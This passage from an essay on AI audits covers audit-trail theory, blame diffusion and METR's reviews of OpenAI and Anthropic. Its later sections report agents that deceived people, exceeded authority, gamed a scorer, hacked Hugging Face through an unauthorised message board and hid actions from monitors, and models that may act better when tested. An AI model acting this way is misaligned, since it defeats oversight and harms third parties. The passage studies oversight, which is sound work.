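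In his 2019 article, Power tries to supply the missing mechanism. He examines the audit trail, the records that connect an organisation's published account of its performance to the events behind it. Staff first create simple, standardised traces of their work, such as ticks on a checklist, and the organisation then combines them into totals, reports and sometimes rankings. Staff may resist at first because the traces leave out most of what they do. But as they keep producing the records, they come to treat the resulting figures as facts about their performance and begin to keep more records than anyone asked for. Power cites research on American law schools, whose deans criticised the rankings of their schools but gave them increasing attention.

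This differs from Meyer and Rowan's picture, in which organisations protect their work from inspection. Power thinks staff often come to embrace the audit trail and lose their doubts about it. That could make a bad measure worse, since people would work hard to improve a number that means little. But the same process can also make a neglected value part of the organisation's daily work. Power's example is again the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which companies first met with defensive box-ticking, but which over time made the value of internal controls publicly visible. He concludes that audit trails can sometimes be effective policy tools, and that decoupling is "not inevitable".

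The article also suggests that staff are likely to accept an audit trail when the checks are part of their work. Airline pilots rarely resist pre-flight checklists, because pilots usually help to design them and because the checks are part of flying safely. Each completed check helps the pilot and leaves a record for an auditor. Staff are more likely to produce records without doing the real work when the records have little to do with their existing jobs. Engineers at an AI developer probably need to record which version of a model they tested for their own work, so an auditor may be able to rely on those records. Staff could more easily meet a 24-hour deadline only on paper if the compliance team had invented it for an audit.

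Power presents these propositions as hypotheses for others to test, and they don't indicate how often auditing strengthens a value and how often it displaces one. One is that an audit trail takes hold faster when the people who keep the records have influence inside the organisation, as risk managers often do. He contrasts risk managers with diversity officers who only run one half-day training session a year and may have nothing but attendance certificates to show for it.

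## The case that audits scatter responsibility

Some critics argue that audits make it harder to hold anyone responsible after a disaster. They say that audits formally assign responsibility, but that in practice nobody ends up responsible, because each person involved has a narrow task and records showing that they completed it. This could happen even if the audit had not falsely reassured anyone beforehand. Most of the supporting research concerns governments, accountants and universities, and one important study is a laboratory game, so applying the argument to frontier developers takes some inference.

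### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame overlap in ordinary speech, but the argument depends on keeping them apart. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson treats people as responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and accountable if they have to answer for it or face sanctions. Liability is legal, and a court can order a liable party to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Blame is the judgement, fair or unfair, that someone was at fault.

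Suppose an engineer at the imagined developer loosens a filter the week after an audit, and a user gets instructions for a weapon. The engineer and any manager who approved the change are responsible. The chief executive may be accountable, if a parliamentary committee can summon her and demand an explanation. The company may be liable to the victims. Newspapers may blame the auditor, even though the auditor never saw the change. Thompson wants accountability to match responsibility, because sanctions are less likely to work when they are imposed on people who couldn't reasonably think themselves responsible.

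The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor, such as an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A developer that only announces a favourable audit doesn't meet this definition, because the public can't question anyone and no consequences need follow. Bovens also points out that many public audit offices can expose mismanagement but rely on parliament to enforce a remedy. A private auditor of a frontier developer may have no equivalent body to rely on.

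### The problem of many hands

Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* describes the problem of many hands in large organisations, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The imagined developer already has engineers, testers, managers and a board, and an audit adds the audit firm's junior staff, the partner who signs the report, and perhaps some outside biologists.

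The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, some people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. An audit seems more likely to fragment responsibility than to create a void. The auditor might be responsible for missing a breach, and an engineer for causing it, while each denies responsibility for the harm as a whole.

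Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks people escape responsibility too easily. He argues that individuals are responsible if their acts or omissions helped to cause an outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. But ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. A launch date at an AI developer creates much the same incentive.

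Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. Anthropic's clause about the risk that other developers already create allows a similar argument. That argument may be a sensible way to decide on a release, but by Thompson's reasoning it wouldn't excuse the company if the model then caused harm.

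Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. Even after investigators have identified everyone's mistakes, they may look small beside an oil spill or a financial crisis. A junior auditor who accepted a poor explanation for some closed cases has done something wrong, but nothing on the scale of a weapons attack.

### Procedures that protect the expert

Experts who expect blame may start to work defensively. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor of company accounts, the primary risk is that the accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that auditors, insurers, governments and other bodies that handle risks for the public were increasingly concerned with the risks to themselves.

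He gave the example of university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to check candidates instead. He also noted that after new rules on money laundering, the press expected accountants and lawyers to protect themselves by sending the authorities many reports. He predicted that audit reports would also become standardized, with "defensive, uninformative wording".

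An auditor of the imagined release would face the same temptation. Suppose she suspects, but can't prove, that the weapons filter misses subtle questions. If she writes this down and an attack follows, her note will be evidence that the firm had a warning and passed the developer anyway. The firm is safer if she leaves out her suspicion and states that the review covered only how quickly staff dealt with flagged conversations, but the people who rely on the report are then worse off.

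Power thinks such an auditor's defensive behaviour is rational for each person rather than cowardly, and that each rule behind it is reasonable on its own. Together, though, the rules lead people to keep their honest opinions private or bury them in disclaimers. He also doubts that softer liability rules for auditors would change much, because defensiveness has become part of how organisations work.

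The lecture offers little systematic evidence. Power calls his survey of old accountancy magazines "impressionistic", and he doesn't measure whether time spent on secondary risk reduces time spent on primary risk. Fear of blame can also improve an audit, and the French firm that kept its auditors fearful evidently believed it did. The danger is greatest when an auditor can avoid blame without finding the problem, for example by narrowing the audit's scope.

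### When only the records count

The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright began studying auditing after it changed their own work in universities. In *Audit Culture* (2024), they argue that managers confuse accountability with accountancy. Answering to the public then comes to mean scoring well on measures of productivity and efficiency, and anything the measures leave out becomes hard to see or discuss. An LSE summary of Power's research, *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, reports that risk management overlooked risks that arise between organisations.

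The interview *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* describes how auditing can push blame downwards. A government hands a service to an agency and judges it by performance indicators. The agency's top managers concentrate on the indicators, which lets them ignore failures that front-line staff know about. When the service goes wrong, the usual response is to blame the workers or demand more management reform.

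Something similar could happen to the analyst who spends two days on one odd conversation. If an attack later goes undetected, the log will record that she missed her deadlines and her manager met the team's target, but not that she was the only person looking for the right thing.

Shore and Wright's evidence comes largely from public services, where numbers and rankings have often replaced professional judgement. Safety frameworks depend more on written argument. Shore and Wright don't oppose auditing, and they recommend more narrative accounts of work, which is roughly what a risk report is. Their criticism therefore applies more to a compliance review that counts late cases than to an outside review of the reasoning in a risk report.

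### Delegating a decision to avoid blame

Leaders may also involve others in a decision so that the others take the blame. Machiavelli advised princes to let other people carry out unpopular measures, and *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) gives modern examples. Morris Fiorina argued that legislators give regulatory agencies broad mandates partly to disguise their responsibility for the results. One company that supplied temporary executives advertised that its executives could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the next leader could start untainted.

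Such examples suggest a motive, but they don't show that the tactic works. Bartling and Fischbacher tested it with students in Zurich. Each group of four had a decider, a deputy and two receivers, and the group shared 20 points, with each point worth about $2.40. The decider could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the deputy 9 each and the receivers 1 each. He could also hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the others. All receivers stated in advance how they would punish in each possible case.

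| What happened | Average points taken from the decider | Average points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider delegated and the deputy chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Delegating cut the decider's punishment for an unfair split by more than two-thirds. Deciders apparently expected this: 56% delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Each percentage is based on only about 35 deciders, but the difference is statistically significant. Delegating also earned the most, an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

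In another version, deciders could delegate only to a die with a 40% chance of landing on the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 from deciders who had chosen that split themselves. Another group played the original game for ten rounds. Receivers didn't learn to punish delegation more harshly, and the share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

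### From the laboratory to an audit

The deputy in the game makes the decision, whereas an auditor normally checks a decision that the developer still has to make. Receivers mainly punished whoever made the final choice, so the simplest reading is that a developer would keep most of the blame for a bad release. The game resembles an audit more closely if a certificate works as permission to release, because the auditor then makes a decision too.

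Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman which suggests that using a go-between can reduce the blame on a decider, even when the go-between has almost no discretion. The decider could take money from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left with a recipient. Observers punished the decider less for taking everything this way than for keeping the money directly, although the intermediary had nothing left to share. An auditor bound by a narrow contract might similarly reduce the blame on a developer.

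The game is a poor guide to audits for other reasons too. Receivers saw every move, while the public sees little of an audit. The deputy had no expertise, so delegating could improve the decision only by luck, whereas a real auditor may prevent the harm altogether. The players were anonymous students with small sums at stake, and no court could hold them responsible.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that helps to show what might carry over. For each person, an observer adds up how much that person's actions changed the probability of the bad outcome, and counts a negative total as zero. With Δ for this total, person *i*'s share of responsibility is

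max(Δᵢ, 0) / Σ max(Δⱼ, 0),

where the sum covers all the people involved and leaves out chance. The measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of intentions and 21% for one of outcomes alone.

Suppose observers think the imagined release has a 10% chance of ending in harm. The developer commissions an audit that the observers believe is strict, and their estimate falls to 6%. The auditor passes the model, which raises the estimate to 8%, and the developer releases the model, which raises the estimate to 10%. The developer's actions add up to −4 + 2 = −2 percentage points, which counts as zero, and the auditor's decision adds 2. If harm follows, the auditor bears all the responsibility.

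If observers think the auditor would pass anything, the chance of disaster stays at 10% through the audit and rises to 12.5% when the developer releases the model, so the developer bears all the responsibility. Overestimating audits could therefore reassure people before a disaster and lead them to hold the developer less responsible afterwards.

Real observers would probably blame the developer more than the responsibility measure suggests. In the game, when the deputy chose unfairly, the decider had only 2% of the responsibility by that measure but received about a quarter of the pair's total punishment.

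### One harmful release

Suppose that four months after the imagined release, someone with a biology degree makes a weapon with the model's help. He had spread his questions over dozens of harmless-looking conversations, and the filter flagged none of them. An inquiry interviews everyone who handled the release.

The developer's chief executive approved it after reading a favourable test report, a clean audit and a recommendation from the safety committee. She isn't a biologist, and nobody asked her to decide whether the filter could stop a patient attacker. The committee members had to decide whether the evidence met the framework's standard, and it did. They had no authority to change that standard, which the board had set two years earlier.

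The evaluator had three weeks to test the filter, and her contract covered only single conversations. The filter blocked 97% of her attempts, and she reported the other 3%. It wasn't her job to decide whether 3% was acceptable. The auditor had agreed to check compliance, and found that staff had run the required tests on the right version and that both officials had signed. He noticed that the framework didn't mention attacks spread over many conversations, but his contract didn't cover whether the framework was adequate. The regulator received the framework and the audit certificate on time. The law let her punish a false filing, but she had no power to approve or refuse a release.

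All of these people may be telling the truth. Each answered a reasonable question, but nobody decided whether the remaining risk was low enough to justify the release.

By Thompson's criteria, this isn't a true responsibility void. The chief executive had the authority to ask the missing question, and she should have known that narrow contracts leave gaps. The board may share the responsibility for a standard that ignored patient attackers. The auditor knew about the gap and could at least have mentioned it. But the inquiry would have to establish all this while the people involved defended themselves with documents that supported their excuses.

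The audit didn't create the gap, since the chief executive could have pointed to the committee and the evaluator without it. It gave her one more document to cite, perhaps the most persuasive one because it came from an independent firm. The critics are right that an audit can make responsibility harder to establish, but this example doesn't support the stronger claim that an audit makes responsibility disappear.

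### How an audit can fix responsibility

A defender of audits can reply that a better audit would have exposed the gap. Suppose the framework had required the chief executive to sign a statement before release, accepting the remaining risk and listing the known weaknesses. The auditor would check the date and confirm that the list included the 3% of attempts that got through and the lack of tests on longer attacks. The chief executive could no longer claim she didn't know about these weaknesses, and the evaluator could prove that she had passed on the warning. An unsigned statement, or one dated after the release, would also be informative.

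Thompson himself proposes a similar remedy, in which organisations give specific people the job of finding and correcting structural faults. He admits that this involves more people, but says their duties would be more precise. These overseers need both independence and knowledge of the organisation, but the people who know it best often have friends there. Someone may also have to oversee the overseers. Thompson thinks this is easier to avoid if bodies with different tasks work side by side than if each new body supervises the last.

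Thompson defends naming who decided what with the example of the 9/11 Commission, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its report described failures to share information without identifying who should have shared it. He argues that this weakened its proposals, since nobody can redesign a job without knowing which decisions went wrong in it. An audit report has the same weakness if it finds "inconsistent application of controls" but names no role, which it could do without calling for anyone to be punished.

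Making named people responsible causes problems too. Power describes internal control as a "responsibility allocation system" and thinks this is partly why it makes people defensive. An executive who could be ruined for signing may demand several more opinions, and each opinion adds someone else to blame. Power would prefer workplaces where people can admit mistakes and a public that accepts that a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong.

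The named owner may also be a scapegoat. Pendleton Herring, whom Bartling and Fischbacher quote, wrote in 1940 that an American president should hand responsibility to subordinates who "can be disgraced and removed" if they fail. A head of safety who signs every release but can't stop one could be blamed in the same way. As written, Anthropic's policy avoids this, because the two people who approve a risk report also make the final decision on deployment.

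The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers that sign it to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act, which include requesting information and recalling models, were due to start in August 2026.

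Allocating responsibility gives an auditor something definite to check, but it could still leave the gap in the imagined release. The developer might make one manager responsible for testing, another for the filter and a third for the audit, with nobody responsible for judging the remaining risk. In a useful review, the auditor would therefore find out who has to make that judgement, whether they see the test results and whether they can refuse a release.

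### Where the three cases part

Advocates of audits expect a developer under audit to take more care. Among the critics, Power expects it to reshape its work around whatever auditors can check, while those who worry about scattered responsibility expect its staff to protect themselves. All three would predict more paperwork, so evidence that developers keep better records doesn't show who is right. Changes in what developers test, fix or delay would be stronger evidence.

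They also disagree about whether changing how auditors are paid can make them independent enough. In the imagined release, a fixed fee wouldn't stop the client who writes the contract from choosing which questions the auditor leaves out.

Advocates want auditors to have more access, but Power's work suggests that auditors may use it mostly to examine control systems. Auditors with access also can't plead ignorance, so those worried about blame may not want much of it.

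Advocates want standards with clearer commitments. Critics reply that staff may follow those commitments to the letter, and that everyone who does will have a defence when the commitment itself was inadequate.

Advocates and critics also disagree about whether customers would act on a bad report. If nobody with power over the developer responds, the audit doesn't amount to accountability in Bovens' sense.

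Finally, advocates expect a good audit to show who failed, while the critics in this section expect blame to move to the auditor or a junior employee, or to spread so thinly that nobody has to answer for the harm. Bartling and Fischbacher's game makes the critics' view plausible, but only cases where an audited organisation failed can show how courts, regulators and the public divide the blame.

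## Whether outside reviews have changed what AI developers do

A developer can respond to a critical review in several ways, some of which improve safety much more than others. Suppose a reviewer of the imagined release finds that staff tested the weapons filter only against single conversations. The developer could admit this in its risk report, test the filter against longer attacks, improve the filter, or hold the model back until the filter works. An admission helps readers, and a better test may expose the weakness, but the public is no safer until the developer changes the filter or the release.

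Since 2025, outside reviewers, most of them from METR, have completed enough reviews at frontier developers to give a first idea of how developers commonly respond. They mainly examined how developers tested their models or argued that the models were safe. None of the reviews described here was a compliance review, so they offer only indirect evidence about that kind of audit.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

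OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights and train it further. An attacker could remove the model's refusals and teach it about weapons. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the "High" thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. METR reviewed the method for this test.

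The reviewers read a draft paper and a description of the training data and tasks. They also read transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model fine-tuned in the same way, and questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

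METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, partly addressed one and declined eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Partly addressed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

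OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, which matches METR's count if OpenAI included the one it partly addressed. It carried out five of the six that METR considered most urgent, but only three of the other eleven. OpenAI gave its reasons for declining the rest in the model card, the technical document it published with the model. The scope of the review may explain one refusal, since an early version of OpenAI's guidelines invited suggestions about safeguards but the final version didn't.

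Some of the changes were substantive. METR was especially concerned about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a misleading score on it could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as "High". METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of the test because the old one had overstated their performance. OpenAI also added procedures with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data, which made the imitation attack a better preparation for the test.

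OpenAI only partly addressed METR's recommendation about the thresholds themselves. METR had asked which results would lead OpenAI to class a model as "High", and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore confirm that the tests had improved, but not that OpenAI had decided in advance how to interpret the results.

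The gpt-oss review is the best-documented case of outsiders changing a developer's tests. METR checked its six urgent recommendations against OpenAI's published paper and believed the company had at least partly addressed all of them. OpenAI agrees in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside advice altered the fine-tuning process. Other outside reviewers also made recommendations, so METR may not deserve all the credit. In the same post, OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it gives no example of a release that an assessor delayed or altered.

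### Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) on 20 August 2025 and published its review ten weeks later. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the wishes of their developer or users, and described itself as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's policy. Both models were already in public use, so the review came too late to affect the decisions to release them.

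Besides the unredacted report, the reviewers saw an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier tests. They also saw the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. It interviewed one employee to check the answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

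One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning to argue that Opus 4 wasn't pursuing harmful goals. That argument is weaker if training penalised the model for writing down harmful reasoning, because the model might have learned to leave the reasoning out and still act on it. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

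This supports the advocates' claim that outsiders notice things insiders miss. The reviewers' question was enough to make Anthropic's staff check, so the reviewers didn't need to find the mistake themselves. Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce this training pressure in future models, which would change how it builds them.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of their review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. They confirmed the revisions by reading the new text, but couldn't verify some of the facts it relied on, such as Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

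The next review took about a month. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major objections. First, Opus 4.6 might detect when it was being tested and behave better than usual, which would make Anthropic's behavioural tests less informative. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

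Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. When METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report but had not yet seen them.

The two major objections remained. Both resembled METR's October 2025 advice to test whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real use, and to find better ways to estimate the upper limit of their abilities. Less than five months later, METR still found the evidence on both points too weak. Anthropic may have been working on these problems, but it responded to criticism of its text much faster than to criticism of its tests. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding tool,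 Claude Code, instead of 10%. This would change a safeguard, but the review doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed.

A third review, which began in March 2026 and appeared in May, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. The reviewers had seen an internal critique of the report, the questions in the staff survey and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

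The survey was the main problem. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five employees first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to discuss these. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

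METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement but had not confirmed the correction when it published an updated review that assumed it. METR also recommended improving the survey's design with more participants, more neutral questions and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field during months of public use. The absence of such reports was informative only because Anthropic had already released the model, so this kind of evidence can't help a developer decide whether to release one.

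In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR didn't publish its review of that part of the report until October, so the review can't explain the change. METR's earlier criticisms may have contributed, or Anthropic may have been more worried about its newer models.

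The headline refers to another disclosure in the same report, about eleven months of contractors' conversations with the company's models. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its reviews could therefore have been sound and still had little chance of finding a problem with those filters.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has written a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as an example of how an assessor with access to non-public data and answers to follow-up questions could reach public conclusions. The post mentions no change that Anthropic made in response to the review. It also complains that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, although outsiders had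 examined other risks. If that is correct, Anthropic had not made this kind of review a routine part of its releases.

### A warning to four developers and a breach at one

In the spring of 2026 METR carried out its own assessment of four companies, rather than reviewing a single company's argument. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examined whether AI agents (models that do long tasks with little supervision) could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission.

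According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to run a small unauthorized operation. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a serious effort by the company to stop it. METR expected operations that are harder to stop to become much more plausible within months. One of its researchers had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

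Each company received a private report as well as the public one, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. The companies may have made changes in response to the private reports, but METR doesn't mention any changes in its public account of the project.

METR had also warned that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Faults in the evaluation had given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. METR's outside warning was accurate but not enough to prevent the breach, though OpenAI may have taken it seriously and had too little time to change its experiments.

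OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what had happened (*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, Fortune, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back twice to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

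The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. If all three had spent six eight-hour days only reading transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one, and each was extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also found that the agents in the transcripts had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of those assessed, though always on a small scale. Both the transcripts and the AI analysis of them could therefore be misleading, a combination that auditors of paper records rarely face.

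OpenAI used the investigation when it wrote its own account of the breach. But Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to review OpenAI's planned fixes, so they did not check the monitoring that OpenAI has since made mandatory. CNA reported that METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot in July and August and found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting production, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

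### What the developers changed

The table lists the changes that followed each review. A dash means that the published accounts described above don't report one.

| Review | Wording | Tests | Safeguards | Release decision | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Clearer account of the imagined attacker | Corrected and extended | One suggestion, declined | Outside the scope | The reviewers, from OpenAI's published paper |
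| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Claim about training corrected | – | Changes to future training suggested | Models already public | The reviewers, from the revised report |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Several arguments revised | – | – | Model already public | The reviewers, from a revised draft |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Correction expected | – | – | Model already public | Nobody by the time of publication |
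| SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report | – | – | – | – | – |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | OpenAI's account drew on the review | – | Fixes outside the scope | – | The reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's account in advance |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | – | – | Flaws fixed, according to OpenAI | – | OpenAI only |

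Developers most often changed what they had written. These changes can matter because executives, boards and governments may rely on a risk report when making decisions. The correction about Anthropic's training, for instance, affects how far anyone should trust the company's reading of its models' reasoning. But a developer can also satisfy a reviewer by removing a claim it can't support, without reducing the danger. A drop from six significant issues to three therefore doesn't show whether the danger decreased.

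If Power is right that organisations reshape themselves to be auditable, outside reviews should lead to better documents and little change elsewhere. Anthropic's record so far fits this fairly well. The gpt-oss review fits it less well, because OpenAI changed how it trained and tested its model in response to outside advice.

None of the reviews is known to have changed a release decision, but few of them could have. Only the gpt-oss review clearly came before a release, and METR had no mandate to judge that release. A fairer test would be a review of whether a launch should go ahead, completed before the launch date.

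The record is also small, and METR took part in every review in the table except SecureBio's, so the results may reflect METR's own work as much as outside review in general. The developers volunteered, and a company that invites reviewers is probably more willing than others to act on their advice. Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews, a power METR hopes future agreements will remove. There is no sign that Anthropic used the veto, but a developer with that power could keep the harshest reviews out of the public record.

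It is also hard to know what the developers would have done without the reviews, because there is no comparison group. In 2025 an internal team at Anthropic criticised the same sabotage report at about the same time as the outside review, and might eventually have asked the same question about training. OpenAI might already have planned to correct ProtocolQA.

A developer could learn more about the effect of outside review by picking half the sections of a risk report at random for it. Six months later, people who didn't know which sections had been reviewed could count the weaknesses remaining in each half. More simply, every reviewer could return to check what the developer did about each recommendation, as METR partly did with gpt-oss.

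### What prompted the 2026 pauses

OpenAI made much larger changes in 2026 than any in the table. The breach at Hugging Face is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, and Fortune reports that the company hadn't known its agents were attacking the platform.

Outside reviewers may still have influenced that pause. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, two days after Wijk and colleagues finished their last visit, and the reviewers had been reporting privately to the company. But they were at OpenAI only because of the breach, and they did not publish their findings until 26 August. At most, they probably affected how OpenAI used the pause or how long it lasted.

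In September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. News agencies attributed the pause to an incident rather than an audit, though they differed on which incident. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around restrictions on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

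OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is evidence that a developer's own test results can lead it to cancel a planned launch. But the decision followed a summer of embarrassing breaches, and OpenAI might have been less cautious a year earlier.

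No audit is known to have prompted any of these decisions. Outsiders could have contributed indirectly by improving the tests that a developer's own staff run, as METR did for gpt-oss. But METR's advice on gpt-oss was about whether attackers could retrain a model for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and there is no evidence that it influenced the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

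## Whether audits have changed conduct in other industries

Nobody knows what frontier developers would have done without outside reviews. Researchers studying other industries have come closer to answering that kind of question by comparing organisations that faced a check with similar ones that didn't. In the best studies, a lottery decided who faced the check, so the groups should otherwise have differed only by chance.

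Those studies concern village roads and workplace injuries, which are very different from AI. Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, is the scheme most like a voluntary safety framework, but the evidence on it is weaker and much less encouraging.

### A lottery for audits in Indonesia

In 2003 and 2004, villages in Java were surfacing dirt roads with government grants, typically about $8,800, and part of the money routinely went missing. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in 608 of these villages for *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). A lottery selected 283 villages that were certain to be audited by the government's development audit agency, while the other 325 kept their usual chance of about 4%. Villages learned of the audit after winning the funding but before starting to build, so they couldn't switch to a project that was harder to check. The auditors would examine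 the accounts and the road, then read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

Olken estimated the missing money independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten small pits in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and other staff asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village said it had spent. Some material is lost on any building site, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

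In villages that were not guaranteed an audit, 27.7% of the road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is not quite statistically significant by the usual test, but including smaller works such as culverts raises it to 9.1 points, which is significant. One method of analysis, which in effect drops some of the areas, reduces the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points. Olken estimates the overall reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

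The threat of an audit probably caused most of the effect. Villages first audited during construction lost about as much money as those audited only after the road was finished. This is stronger evidence that an audit can change behaviour before it begins than the research on employees that Homewood and colleagues cite. The villages also seem to have spent more on materials and labour, rather than just keeping tidier accounts, although that result isn't statistically significant.

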